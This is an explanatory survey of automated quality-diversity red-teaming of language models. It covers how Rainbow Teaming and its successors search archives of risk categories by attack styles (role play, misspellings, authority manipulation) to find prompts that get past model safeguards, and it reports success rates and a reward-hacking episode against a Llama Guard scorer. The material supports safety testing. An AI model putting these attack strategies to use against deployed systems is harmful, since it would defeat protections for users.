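# Hand-chosen categories in quality-diversity red-teaming of language models

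## How an attack archive works

Red-teaming a language model means trying to make it misbehave, for example by getting it to help with a fraud or produce hateful text, so that its developers learn of the failure before someone exploits it. At first, people wrote the prompts and read the replies themselves. Since about 2022, researchers have also used language models to write the prompts. Quality-diversity red-teaming, a family of these automated methods, searches for prompts that draw harmful responses and keeps the best one it finds of each kind in a grid called the archive. The designers usually choose the kinds before the search starts.

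Three roles recur in this work, and *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model for each. The target is the model under test. The mutator rewrites an existing prompt into a new candidate. The judge either picks the more harmful of two responses from the target or scores a single response. Because the judge rates the response, a menacing prompt that draws a refusal is a failed attack. The attack success rate is the share of tested prompts that draw a response rated harmful by a named classifier or a human.

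### Why a search for the worst prompt narrows

Much automated red-teaming searches more or less directly for the most harmful prompt, without a grid. It trains an attacker, a language model that writes prompts from scratch, and rewards it when its prompts draw harmful responses. *Stable-GFlowNet* (2026) gives the usual formula for the reward. Let $T(y,z)$ be a classifier's rating, from 0 to 1, of how toxic the response $z$ to the prompt $y$ is. The reward $R(y)$ is the average of $T$ over the target model's responses to $y$, and training looks for the attacker whose prompts have the highest average reward.

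An attacker that maximizes its average score does best by writing only its highest-scoring prompt. Suppose prompt A scores 0.9 and prompt B, which works in a different way, scores 0.85. An attacker that writes each half the time averages 0.875, while one that writes only A averages 0.9. The attacker is therefore rewarded for dropping B, although a developer would badly want to know about both. Researchers call this mode collapse.

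Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured how much an attacker's prompts narrow during training. The attacker, the open-weight model Qwen2.5-14B, received a reward of 1 for a successful prompt, 0 for a failed one and nothing for variety. Each round updated the attacker twice, then trained the target, the smaller Phi-4-mini, to refuse the attacks that had worked. After every update, the attacker wrote eight prompts for each of 26 harmful requests from the public benchmark AdvBench. Tava embedded the prompts as vectors, which lie close together when texts are similar, and averaged the distances between prompts for the same request. Dividing this average by the untrained attacker's gives the share of variety that remains. After 24 updates, the share was 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63 in three runs, while first-try success against the original target had risen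 by 81, 58 and 77 percentage points.

In two of the runs, variety rose to 1.41 and 1.66 times its starting level before falling. Tava tried only one reward scheme, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the reward from that of the optimiser. The decision to stop came after a look at interim results, so the confidence intervals are nominal. Because the 26 requests stayed the same throughout, the range of harms could not shrink, and the loss of variety was in the ways of asking.

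The range of harms can also shrink. *Active Attacks* (2025) shows sample prompts from attackers trained with three earlier methods, including one that added a novelty bonus and one that aimed to write prompts in proportion to their reward instead of maximizing it. The prompts from all three fell into a single hazard category, while those from the paper's new method covered 6 of 11 categories, according to a safety classifier. These results come from a table of examples, so they are weaker evidence than Tava's measurements, but they are consistent with them.

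Rewarding variety directly is the obvious remedy, but it has had mixed results. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), adding a diversity term to the training objective slightly reduced the attacker's success inside its training domain, but increased its success outside it and made its attacks more varied. With a different combination of models and settings, the same term made training collapse, and the developers could not explain why. Training can also reduce variety outside red-teaming. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) cites earlier findings that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of tuning chatbots, makes a model's output less varied.

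### From novelty search to MAP-Elites

The archive is an older answer to the same problem. It comes from evolutionary computation, the branch of computer science in which a program copies candidate designs, alters them at random and selects among the results. Researchers in that field had long before run into narrowing and a related difficulty called deception, where the score leads the search away from the goal.

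*Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) used mazes to show that selecting for a higher score can fail to reach a goal. A small neural network steered a simulated robot, which scored higher the closer it finished to the exit. Some dead ends ran close to the exit, so to get out of one, a robot had to move away from the exit and lower its score. In the harder of two mazes, evolution that selected by score found a solution in 3 of 40 runs, compared with 4 of 40 for random selection.

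They then threw the score away. Novelty search, as they named the method, rewards a candidate for behaving differently from the candidates before it. In the maze a robot's behaviour was simply the place where it ended up, and its novelty was the average distance to its $k$ nearest neighbours among earlier behaviours:

$$\rho(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathrm{dist}(x,\mu_i)$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the $i$-th nearest neighbour of $x$ among the current population and a permanent archive of candidates that were novel enough when they first appeared. A robot that stops where many have stopped gets a low novelty score, so the population spreads out and eventually some robot reaches the exit. Novelty search solved the same maze in 39 of 40 runs.

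What counts as different depends on the chosen distance measure, and Lehman and Stanley stress that this choice determines the space the search explores. In one variation of their maze experiment, they described each robot only by its distance from the exit, so robots in separate corridors counted as the same, and the success rate fell to 11 of 40. In another, they removed two outer walls, so a robot could keep being new by wandering into the empty space outside. Novelty search then solved the maze in 5 of 100 runs, and evolution by score solved it in 2.

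Novelty alone is not much use to a red-teamer, since a thousand different prompts may all be harmless. Pugh, Soros and Stanley (2016), in *Quality Diversity*, describe a family of algorithms that search for as many kinds of behaviour as possible and the best example of each. They do this by letting candidates compete only with others of their own kind. To borrow an illustration from Lehman and Stanley, if bears, badgers, butterflies and bacteria all competed on speed in a single contest, even the fastest butterfly would not survive.

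MAP-Elites, introduced by Mouret and Clune (2015) in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, is probably the simplest form of the idea, and attack archives use its vocabulary. A solution $x$ is whatever the search produces, such as a robot design or a prompt. The fitness $f(x)$ is a number that measures how good the solution is, such as the robot's speed. The descriptor function $d(x)$, which Mouret and Clune write as $b$, gives the features that determine the solution's place in the archive, such as height and weight. Each feature is an axis, divided into intervals or categories. A cell is one combination of intervals or categories across all the axes, and its elite is the best solution found for it so far. The goal is to find, for every cell, the $x$ with the highest $f(x)$ among the solutions that $d$ places there.

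The search begins with a batch of random solutions, each of which goes into the cell where it belongs. Then it repeats the following steps until the budget runs out:

1. Sample. Pick a filled cell at random and take its elite.
2. Mutate. Make an altered copy of that elite, $x'$.
3. Evaluate. Run $x'$ and record both its fitness $f(x')$ and its descriptor $d(x')$.
4. Place. Go to the cell that $d(x')$ names, which need not be the parent's cell.
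5. Replace if better. If the cell is empty, or if its elite has lower fitness, $x'$ becomes the elite. Otherwise discard $x'$.

Solutions compete only within their own cell, so a strong tall robot cannot replace a weaker short one. The fourth step matters because a mutant often lands outside its parent's cell, and a mediocre design of one kind can lead to a good design of another. When Mouret and Clune traced the ancestry of four elites, they found ancestors in many distant parts of the grid. In that experiment, which evolved small neural networks to recognise patterns, MAP-Elites also found better single solutions than an evolutionary algorithm that searched only for the best one. They published the work as a preliminary draft and warned that the data might change.

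In this original setting, $d$ is a measurement. The designer can read off a robot's height and weight, but has to let it walk, in simulation or in reality, to measure its energy use. Robotics research still works this way. For example, Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud (2026), in *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity*, give a walking robot's pattern of foot contacts as an example of a descriptor and compute it from a simulated run. The designer chooses which features to measure, but the robot's body and the physics determine the values.

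Researchers also used archives to look for weaknesses in existing systems before applying them to language models. In *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024), the system is an agent that plays simulated football. The solutions are match situations, and the descriptor is the ball's position on a pitch divided into 160 squares. A situation is fitter the further the agent falls short of a reference player in it. Ball position is as easy to measure as height, but a prompt has no such obvious coordinates, so somebody has to decide what its features are. In Rainbow Teaming, they are a risk category and an attack style, each from a fixed list.

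### Coverage and QD-score on a small grid

Researchers usually summarize an archive with two numbers, coverage and the QD-score. Coverage is the share of cells that meet some condition, which varies. In robotics, the cell only has to hold a solution. The denominator also varies. Bendib and colleagues count every cell in the grid, whereas Mouret and Clune leave out cells that no solution could fill, such as those for a physically impossible combination of height and weight. The QD-score, which Pugh and colleagues use as their main measure, is the sum of the fitness of all the elites, with empty cells counted as 0.

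For example, an archive could have two risk categories and three attack styles. The numbers are invented, and fitness runs from 0 (harmless response) to 1.

| | Role play | Misspelling | Appeal to authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fraud** | 0.9 | 0.4 | empty |
| **Hate speech** | 0.7 | empty | 0.2 |

Four of the six cells hold a prompt, so coverage in that sense is 4/6, or about 67%. The QD-score is 0.9 + 0.4 + 0.7 + 0.2 = 2.2.

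Now the mutator produces a prompt that belongs under fraud and misspelling and has a fitness of 0.6. It replaces the elite there, which had a fitness of 0.4, so the QD-score rises to 2.4 while coverage stays at 4/6. A prompt with a fitness of 0.1 in one of the empty cells would have added only 0.1 to the QD-score but raised coverage to 5/6. The two measures also diverge in real runs. In one set of maze experiments by Pugh and colleagues, the archive had 1,024 cells and the highest possible QD-score was 1,024,000. Most runs of MAP-Elites scored between 950,000 and 1,000,000. Three scored much lower, the worst at 421,000, even though their grids were completely full, because many of the cells held robots that never left the first dead end.

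The next candidate is a fraud prompt in the role-play style, worded quite differently from the elite in that cell, with a fitness of 0.85. The elite has 0.9, so the search discards the new prompt, and coverage and QD-score stay the same. The new prompt is B again, which an attacker seeking only the maximum would also discard, and the elite is A. The archive keeps both only if $d$ puts them in different cells. If the designers had split role play into two styles, with A in one and B in the other, the archive would have kept both. The grid would then have eight cells, five of them filled, for a coverage of 62.5% and a QD-score of 3.25. Coverage would be lower than before, even though the archive would hold one more working attack and the target had not changed.

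The choice of descriptor $d$ decides in advance which attacks in an archive can count as different, which ones the search throws away, and what a full grid can mean. A descriptor that a model learns from data, or that a language model proposes, may decide less. Early in the field's history, *Gaining Insight into Quality Diversity* (2016) suggested that it may be possible, and desirable, to free the search from having to define its dimensions. But a machine-made descriptor still sorts prompts into kinds, and those kinds may turn out to be the familiar categories under new names.

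## Rainbow Teaming's grid of risk categories and attack styles

Rainbow Teaming's archive for safety testing is a grid of ten risk categories by ten attack styles, so it holds at most 100 prompts. Samvelyan and colleagues describe the method as the first to apply quality-diversity search to attacks on language models. Several later methods build on its grid.

### Where the two lists come from

Samvelyan and colleagues took six of the ten risk categories from the taxonomy of Llama Guard, a model that Meta trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. These six are violence and hate, sexual content, criminal planning, weapons, drugs and self-harm. The team added discrimination, fraud, hacking and terrorism, and wrote definitions for them similar to Llama Guard's own. Because Llama Guard also helps to measure success, every row of the grid is a harm defined for the classifier, and other harms,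 such as leaks of private data, have no row.

The attack styles are slang, technical terms, role play, authority manipulation, misspellings, word play, emotional manipulation, hypotheticals, historical scenarios and uncommon dialects. Samvelyan and colleagues name no source for this list. Some styles change the wording of a request and others change the story around it, so a single prompt can fit two styles, such as a role play written in dialect. The risk categories overlap too, since planning a terrorist attack is also criminal planning. The team acknowledges that the categories are not mutually exclusive.

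The mutator applies both lists. It uses a single few-shot prompt (an instruction with a few worked examples) for all ten risk categories. The team wrote a separate few-shot prompt by hand for each attack style and withheld these prompts to prevent misuse. Adding a risk category therefore takes little more than a name and a definition for the classifier, while adding a style takes someone who knows it well enough to write examples, so styles that nobody has thought of yet can't be added.

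### One iteration, step by step

To fill the archive at the start, a language model writes prompts from scratch for each risk category, and the mutator rewrites them in the different attack styles. Each later iteration selects a parent prompt to mutate and a target cell in the grid for the new prompt.

Suppose the parent comes from the cell for criminal planning and role play. Every stored prompt has the same chance of becoming the parent. The destination is a separate draw, which favours cells whose current elite is weak. The probability of choosing cell $z'$ is

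$$P(z')=\frac{e^{(1-F[z'])/T}}{\sum_{z}e^{(1-F[z])/T}}$$

where $F[z]$ is the fitness of the elite in cell $z$, which here means Llama Guard's probability that the response is unsafe, and $T$ is a temperature that sets the strength of the preference. Toh, Bhardwaj and Poria (2024), in *Ruby Teaming*, a successor method, print the formula in this form. The pseudocode in the original paper has $e^{F[z]/t}$ instead, which would send the search to the strongest cells, but the comment beside it and the main text both state that the weakest should come first. At the temperature of 0.1 that both teams used, a cell with a fitness of 0.2 is about 1,100 times as likely to be the destination as a cell with a fitness of 0.9.

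To fill the cell for fraud and misspellings, the mutator, an instruction-tuned Llama 2 70B, rewrites the parent prompt once per axis, first to make it about fraud and then to add misspellings. Neither step removes role play that the prompt may have inherited from its parent. The search still files the new prompt under misspellings, even if the role play is why it works.

Next, a filter removes candidates that are too similar to their parents, meaning those with a BLEU score above 0.6. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, measures how much the words and short phrases of two texts overlap. The filter removes about a quarter of the candidates. Without it, the search tends to reuse a highly effective prompt in many cells. But the filter compares each candidate only with its own parent, so it can miss a near-copy of an elite elsewhere in the grid.

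The target then responds to the candidate, and the judge, again Llama 2 70B, compares this response with the target's response to the current elite in the destination cell. The judge does not see the prompts. It votes several times, with the order of the responses swapped, because language models can favour a response based on its position. If the candidate wins a majority of the votes, it replaces the elite.

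The judge's instructions are to pick the more unethical, illegal or dangerous response, and they do not include the cell's risk category. A candidate meant for the fraud row can therefore win its place with a response about hacking, if that response is worse than the one it competes with.

Each candidate takes two calls to the mutator, one to the target and four to the judge. The search handles candidates in batches of 16 to 64, so a run of 2,000 iterations tries at least 32,000 candidates for a grid of 100 cells. A typical run took around two days on a large computing cluster.

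Samvelyan and colleagues use a judge that compares pairs of responses, although comparing fitness scores would take less computation. They chose the judge because language models agree with humans more often when comparing two responses than when grading one, and because no candidate can beat one that already has the maximum score. To test this choice, they replaced the judge with Llama Guard's probability. The resulting prompts did better according to Llama Guard but worse according to GPT-4, and updates to the archive became rare once scores reached the maximum of 1.0. They take this as a sign of reward hacking, in which a search exploits the quirks of its scorer.

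### Labels fixed before the prompt exists

MAP-Elites creates a mutant $x'$, then measures $d(x')$ to find its cell. Rainbow Teaming picks the cell $z'$ first, instructs the mutator to write a prompt that fits it, and stores the result in that cell if it beats any prompt already there. Samvelyan and colleagues define the descriptor function $d$ when they introduce quality-diversity search, but their algorithm never computes it.

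The label on a Rainbow Teaming cell is therefore an assigned descriptor. It comes from the instruction given to the mutator, which the mutator may not have followed. A robot's height is a measured descriptor because it is taken from the finished robot. The difference matters most when a mutation misses its target. A mutant robot that comes out unexpectedly tall is placed in a cell for tall robots. If the mutator is asked for a misspelled fraud prompt and instead writes a clever hypothetical about drugs, the new prompt still competes for the cell of fraud and misspellings, and is never considered for the cell that matches it.

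Samvelyan and colleagues give three reasons for choosing the cell in advance. It removes the need for a classifier to place the prompts, which can be inaccurate. It increases diversity, because a mutator without a assigned cell could neglect whole categories. It also makes the search more efficient, because the search can focus on weak cells and skip those that already hold an effective prompt.

The second and third reasons justify giving the mutator target categories, but not skipping the step of checking which categories the resulting prompt fits, since a search could do both. Only the first reason is an argument against checking, and skipping the check replaces one source of error with another. When the mutator misinterprets a category, the search stores its prompt under the wrong label.

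After the search, the team used two classifiers on the target's responses to compute the attack success rate. GPT-4 rated each response as safe or unsafe in general. Llama Guard counted an attack as successful only if the response violated the risk category assigned to the cell, so its rating also tests the row label to some extent.

Neither classifier checks whether a prompt uses the attack style in its column label, such as slang, and the human evaluation did not check this either. In that evaluation, four of the paper's authors marked 100 responses as harmful or harmless. They agreed with one another 83% of the time, with GPT-4 81% of the time and with Llama Guard 78% of the time. This agreement is decent support for the success rates.

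### Results against the models of 2023 and 2024

After 2,000 iterations, GPT-4 rated about 92% of the archive's prompts as successful against both Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, averaged over three runs. The rate was 98% for the open models Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B, and at least 90% for the larger versions of Llama 2-chat, up to 70B. Judged by Llama Guard, the rate for Llama 2-chat 7B was 95%, even though Llama Guard's condition was stricter. All of these targets date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures are weak evidence about current models.

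The success rates also depended on the system prompt, a standing instruction to the model. Meta originally released Llama 2 with a system prompt that stressed safety, but later dropped it because the model refused too many harmless requests. With that prompt in place, the success rate against Llama 2-chat 7B fell to 51% with GPT-4 as the judge and 74% with Llama Guard.

Rainbow Teaming also tested each archive on models other than its original target. The success rate was on average half the rate on the original target, but it varied widely. Prompts found against Llama 3-Instruct 8B worked 82% of the time on Mistral 7B, while prompts found against Mistral 7B worked 1% of the time on Llama 2-chat 7B. Prompts mostly transferred better from safer models to less safe ones.

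The breadth of the categories probably helped as well. A cell for fraud and role play can hold a prompt about any kind of fraud, so the search can keep whichever kind most readily gets a harmful response from the target. Samvelyan and colleagues also tested narrower categories, replacing the ten risks with the 100 specific harmful requests in JailbreakBench, a public test set. They kept the ten styles and generated 1,000 prompts. They tried each prompt four times and counted it as successful if at least one response was harmful.

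The classifier that comes with JailbreakBench counted 8 successful prompts, covering 7 of the 100 requests. Llama Guard, prompted with the specific requests, counted 66, covering 41. With the same mutator and 2,000 prompts, PAIR, an earlier method in which a language model keeps revising a prompt for one given request, had only 1 success by the first count and 14 by the second. But by either count, Rainbow Teaming's success rate was below 7%, compared with over 90% on the broad categories. The classifiers also applied a narrower test of success, so the change in requests does not explain the whole drop.

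To test whether the archive was useful, the team ran two baselines against Llama 2-chat 7B. No Stepping Stones ignores the stored prompts and writes every candidate from scratch, as was done to fill the archive initially. Same Cell Mutations starts from a stored parent but returns the candidate to the parent's cell, so each cell evolves alone. Rainbow Teaming had a higher success rate than both. The first comparison shows that reusing old prompts helps, and the second suggests that reusing them across cells helps.

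I put less weight on the second comparison, though. Rainbow Teaming draws parents uniformly, so a baseline that returns each candidate to its parent's cell also removes the preference for weak cells. The experiment cannot separate the two effects.

The team tried an archive because they thought a prompt that works for criminal planning might need only small changes to work for hacking, and the gain from reuse is consistent with this. Training Llama 2-chat 7B on prompts from the archives made it much harder to attack, and Samvelyan reports in his thesis that Rainbow Teaming helped evaluate and improve the safety of Meta's Llama 3 models.

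### Other grids and the limits the team stated

The grid's axes don't have to be risk categories and attack styles. For trivia questions, Samvelyan and colleagues used three axes: ten topics, four question words (who, what, when and where) and ten bands of length, from 24 to 96 characters. An attack here is a factual question that Llama 2-chat 7B answers worse than the larger Llama 2-chat 70B, and it gets a fitness of 1. Any other question gets 0.1 if its cell is empty, so that it can serve as a parent. Otherwise the search discards it.

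In the trivia experiment, Rainbow Teaming, which derived new questions from stored parents, filled 97% of the cells and reached a mean fitness of 0.91. A baseline that wrote each question from scratch filled 90% and reached 0.79. The baseline's empty cells were mainly those for short questions. A cell counts as filled if it holds any question, even one that the target answers correctly.

The cybersecurity grid crosses ten tactics from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of how attackers target computer systems, with ten bands of prompt length. Length is the only axis in the paper that a program can measure exactly, by counting characters. An automated benchmark, CyberSecEval, rated every prompt in the finished archives as successful against all four target models. Human experts put the success rate at 94% and 92% for the two smaller models and 80% for the two larger ones.

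Samvelyan and colleagues name two limits of the grid. Its features and categories are fixed in advance, and the team suggests that future work could discover them automatically. Its size also caps the number of prompts, although adding categories or keeping several prompts per cell would raise the cap. *AutoRedTeamer* (2025), which presents a rival method, makes a similar point about the first limit. Its comparison of automated methods lists Rainbow Teaming as unable to add new attacks.

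### What the successors changed

Three successors to Rainbow Teaming change the search to make it more effective. *Ruby Teaming* (Toh and colleagues) gives each cell a memory. *Ferret* (Pala, Toh and colleagues, 2025) generates several candidates at each step and keeps the best. *RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) lets each cell hold many prompts. The table compares their axes with Rainbow Teaming's.

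| Method | Risk axis | Style axis | What a cell holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming, Samvelyan and colleagues | Ten risks, six of them from Llama Guard | Ten hand-chosen styles | One prompt |
| Ruby Teaming, Toh and colleagues | Replaced with eleven risks from MLCommons | Unchanged | One prompt, plus a memory of three earlier ones |
| Ferret, Pala and colleagues | The same eleven as Ruby Teaming | Apparently unchanged | One prompt |
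| RainbowPlus, Dang and colleagues | Rainbow Teaming's ten | Unchanged | Every prompt above a threshold |

#### Ruby Teaming

Toh and colleagues give each cell of the archive a memory of its three most recent successful prompts, with a short critique of each by another language model. The mutator reads these before it writes the next candidate for that cell. A memory of three prompts worked better than one of two or four. Toh and colleagues describe the memory as a third dimension of the archive, but it does not sort prompts into kinds as a descriptor does.

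Toh and colleagues changed the risk list because they measured success with Llama Guard 2, a newer version of the classifier. They used the eleven categories it supports from the taxonomy of MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks. The new category of non-violent crimes includes fraud, hacking, drug offences and unlicensed firearms, which Rainbow Teaming spreads over four rows. Prompts that could have held 40 cells in the old grid would now compete for 10. Privacy, intellectual property and specialist advice (such as medical or legal advice) gained their own rows.

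Against Llama 2-chat 7B, Ruby Teaming reached a success rate of 74%, compared with 54% for the paper's own version of Rainbow Teaming. The largest gains were in the new rows, where the rate rose from 0% to 70% for specialist advice and from 30% to 90% for privacy. Both methods scored 0% on child sexual exploitation.

The 54% is far below the original paper's 92% to 95% for the same target. Toh and colleagues say they could not reproduce the original results precisely and mainly blame their mutator, which had 7 billion parameters instead of 70 billion. The risk list and the classifier had also changed, so the two figures do not measure quite the same thing.

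Toh and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to write variants of the 81 successful prompts in their archive while keeping the risk and style similar. Of the 271 variants they collected, 61% worked. Evidently, more than one prompt can work for the same cell, though the archive keeps only one per cell.

#### Ferret

At each step, Ferret's mutator writes several candidates for the destination cell. Llama Guard 2 classifies them by risk, and the search discards those that do not match the row. A scoring model ranks the rest, and the best one replaces the elite if it scores higher. Pala and colleagues added the risk check because small mutators may not understand the categories well. Their results cover the same eleven risks as Ruby Teaming's. Each risk's success rate is a multiple of one tenth, which is consistent with a list of ten styles.

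With this check, Ferret partly returns to measured descriptors. The search still assigns the cell first, but it then verifies one of the two labels. If a candidate turns out to belong to another row, Ferret discards it, whereas MAP-Elites would move it to that row.

Pala and colleagues' results also show how often an attack's assigned risk can be wrong. When they ran Rainbow Teaming with a small mutator against Llama 2-chat 7B, GPT-4 rated 92% of the attacks as successful, but Llama Guard 2, which checks for the assigned risk, rated only 49% as successful. The gap was widest for child sexual exploitation, at 90 percentage points or more. For privacy, GPT-4 counted nine of ten attacks as successful and Llama Guard 2 only two. Adding the risk check to Rainbow Teaming, without any of Ferret's other changes, raised Llama Guard 2's figure to 89% and lowered GPT-4's to 81%.

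The simplest explanation is that many of the prompts drew responses that were harmful in a way that didn't match the label. Part of the improvement comes from using Llama Guard 2 both to run the check and to measure success. The full version of Ferret reached 95% on the same measure, so the check on the labels accounts for most of the gain over Rainbow Teaming and the extra candidates for little of it. The pattern was the same for Llama 3-Instruct 8B, with 60% for Rainbow Teaming, 92% with the check and 94% for Ferret.

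(A different method, *FERRET* (2026), has the same name but attacks over several turns of conversation, with images as well as text.)

#### RainbowPlus

Dang and colleagues drop the contest for a single place. In RainbowPlus, a small version of Llama Guard 3 scores each candidate's response from 0 to 1, and every candidate that scores above 0.6 joins the cell:

$$G[z'] \leftarrow G[z'] \cup \{x' : f(x') > 0.6\}$$

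where $G[z']$ is the set of prompts in the cell. Dang and colleagues write that they refined and expanded Llama Guard's categories, but their ten risks and ten styles are the ones that Rainbow Teaming already used.

Against Ministral 8B, a small model from Mistral, RainbowPlus collected an average of 10,418 prompts per run (about 104 per cell), compared with 100 per run for Rainbow Teaming. Dang and colleagues report that the two methods produce equally varied wording, each scoring 0.84 on 1 minus self-BLEU, where higher means more varied. However, they scored a version of RainbowPlus that keeps only the best prompt in each cell, so the score does not measure how varied the 104 prompts within a cell are.

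The scoring method also brings back the problem that led Samvelyan and colleagues to use pairwise comparison. RainbowPlus selects prompts with the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 and measures success with the 8-billion-parameter version. If the two make the same mistakes, the search can exploit them and the measurement will not detect this.

In Dang and colleagues' experiments, the success rate of Rainbow Teaming ranged from 54% to 64% on Ministral 8B, depending on the set of starting prompts, and from 3% to 14% on Google's Gemma 2 9B. RainbowPlus, when it kept the best prompt in each cell, reached 96% to 97% on Ministral and 66% to 91% on Gemma. The Rainbow Teaming figures probably understate what the method can do, because the mutator had only 3 billion parameters and the runs lasted only 1,000 iterations. Dang and colleagues describe Rainbow Teaming as producing one candidate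 per iteration, while RainbowPlus produces 20. If their baseline ran that way, it tried about ten candidates per cell, compared with more than 300 in the original experiments. Their pseudocode also repeats the formula that favours the strongest cells, though their code may not have used it.

Dang and colleagues also tested RainbowPlus on the 400 harmful requests of HarmBench, another public test set, counting a request as a success if at least one prompt worked. RainbowPlus succeeded on 79% of the requests against Llama 2 7B Chat but on only 6% against GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model from 2025. AutoDAN-Turbo, a method that develops its own attack strategies during a warm-up phase, succeeded on 20.5% against GPT-4.1 Nano. Dang and colleagues suggest that RainbowPlus did worse because it has no warm-up phase. They also list the manual choice of axes as a limitation, since it makes the method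 hard to adapt to harms and attack strategies outside the taxonomy.

The layout has also carried over to newer kinds of attack. *RedTWIZ* (2025) adapts it to multi-turn conversations meant to make a target write malicious code, and its archive is again a grid of ten malicious categories by ten attack styles. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) moves from storing prompts to producing a varied set of attackers.

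## How far the axes decide what counts as new

Samvelyan and colleagues describe Rainbow Teaming as open-ended, although every prompt it stores has to go under headings they wrote beforehand. Whether the description is fair depends on which of at least four meanings we give to "new attack".

### Four senses of "new"

A prompt can be new in its wording alone, such as a role-play fraud prompt that reads quite differently from the one already in the cell for fraud and role play. A prompt can also combine known categories for the first time, such as the first hacking prompt in an uncommon dialect, in a grid that already has hacking prompts in other styles and dialect prompts about other risks.

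A new category is an extra entry on an existing axis. Samvelyan and colleagues mention prompting in foreign languages among the known ways of attacking a model, but it is not one of their ten styles, the nearest of which is uncommon dialects. A new axis is another way in which prompts can differ, whatever their risk and style, such as the number of turns in the conversation. Adding an eleventh style expands a grid of 100 cells to 110, while adding an axis with three values expands it to 300 and requires sorting every stored prompt again.

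A search can store a new prompt, reward it (prefer it because it is new) or recognise it (give it a label that separates it from the prompts already in the archive). The table shows what happens in a grid like Rainbow Teaming's.

| What is new | Stored? | Rewarded for being new? | Recognised as new? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording, in a known cell | Only if it beats the elite | No, though a filter removes near-copies of the parent | No |
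| Combination of known categories | Yes | Yes, since the search favours weak cells | Yes |
| Category on a known axis | Only under an old label | No | No |
| Axis | Only with its value on that axis unrecorded | No | No |

A new combination gets its own cell in the grid only if it joins categories from different axes. *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (Mitra, 2026) describes a system in which a program assembles each attack from ready-made parts, including a primary strategy and sometimes a secondary one. Only the primary strategy helps to decide the cell. Role play backed by an appeal to authority therefore competes with plain role play for the same cell, as if the two differed only in wording.

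### Exploring a space and changing it

Margaret Boden, in *Creativity in a Nutshell*, makes a similar distinction for human creativity. Some creative ideas are unfamiliar combinations of familiar ones. Others come from exploring a conceptual space, her term for a structured style of thought such as the limerick or an area of chemistry. She compares this to a driver who leaves the motorway and finds a village that was always on the map but that the driver had never noticed. The most surprising ideas come from transforming the space, so that people can think things they could not have thought before.

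Filling an empty cell produces an example of a combination the grid already includes, whereas adding a style or an axis changes the grid. Boden allows for small changes as well as large ones, and a new style is a much smaller change than a new axis.

*A preliminary framework for description, analysis and comparison of creative systems*, by the computer scientist Geraint Wiggins (2006), helps to locate a point where the comparison fails. Wiggins puts Boden's account into symbols. $U$ is the universe of all possible concepts, and the conceptual space $C$ is some or all of it. Three sets of rules determine which members of $U$ belong to $C$ ($R$), how a creator moves from one concept to the next ($T$), and how good a concept is ($E$). Wiggins lets $T$ lead outside $C$ because real creators do not always stay within the rules of their style.

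In an attack archive, $U$ would be every possible prompt, $T$ the mutator's instructions and the rule that picks the next cell, and $E$ the judge. Almost nothing in Rainbow Teaming acts as $R$. Its descriptors are assigned, so a candidate can enter a cell whether or not it matches the label, and the archive could in principle hold any prompt. Wiggins points out that where $C$ equals $U$, exploration could reach everything and transformation would be unnecessary. Boden's map limits which thoughts a person can have, whereas Rainbow Teaming's lists limit which differences between prompts count. Ferret's risk check, which discards candidates that don't match their row's label, comes closer to a real $R$.

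Wiggins also gives a reason not to rank the four senses of "new" by how much they change the grid. Some members of a space are so hard to find that finding one matters more than many transformations of the space. Likewise, a new wording that gets past a well-defended target is more useful to the target's developers than a new style that works no better than the old ones.

Boden's other distinction, between ideas new to the person who has them and ideas new in history, also applies. Rainbow Teaming started its safety experiments with no example prompts, so its first successful role-play prompt counted as progress, although attackers were already using role play. The algorithm does not compare prompts with the published record.

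### The closed-list argument

The last two rows of the table follow from a short argument:

1. The archive keeps only prompts that the search has placed in a cell.
2. Every cell is a combination of categories from lists that the designers closed before the search began.
3. The same lists steer the mutator, which writes each candidate for a chosen cell.
4. So the search cannot register a new category or a new axis as new.

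Every stored prompt is filed under a category named in advance, so none can receive a new label, whether or not the search is steered. Steering adds the prediction that unforeseen kinds of attack will also be rare among the candidates, because it directs the search only toward the named categories.

One reply is that designers can keep more prompts. Samvelyan and colleagues suggest also collecting prompts from earlier states of the archive, which they think could make the final dataset about ten times larger. RainbowPlus already keeps every prompt above a threshold. Someone who reads a hundred fraud prompts from the role-play cell may well notice that a dozen share an unnamed trick, which makes the first premise less restrictive than it sounds. But the prompts still carry the old labels, so someone has to read them to find the trick.

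A more serious reply is to add a cell for "none of these". The list then covers every possible prompt, and prompts that fit no named category are labelled as such. Rainbow Teaming could not do this by instruction alone. Its mutator learns each style from handwritten examples, and examples for "none of these" would define an eleventh style. The designers would have to add a classifier for finished prompts.

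Suppose the designers added a cell for prompts that fit none of their categories. If the cell held one prompt, all the unforeseen kinds of attack would compete for a single place, which archives exist to prevent. If it held many, the designers would have to sort them, because the search could detect that a prompt falls outside the list but not whether two such prompts differ in kind. The cell would also miss new axes. A role-play prompt that succeeds because of its extreme length still fits "role play", so the classifier would not send it to the new cell.

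The premise about steering is the weakest of the three. "Role play" covers any character in any situation, and the mutator is a language model that can invent details nobody foresaw. It can also fail to follow its instructions at all, as the small mutator in Pala and colleagues' experiments seems to have done. Still, Samvelyan and colleagues write that the features determine which kinds of variety the search prioritises, especially because they also direct the mutations.

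When the mutator doesn't follow its instructions, an unforeseen attack may end up in the archive under the wrong label, where a careful reader can find it. The archive keeps the attack only if the cell's existing elite is weaker. If the mutator was prompted for slang but produced a foreign language, the archive records the success under slang, so a developer who responds by training the target on slang has probably fixed the wrong weakness.

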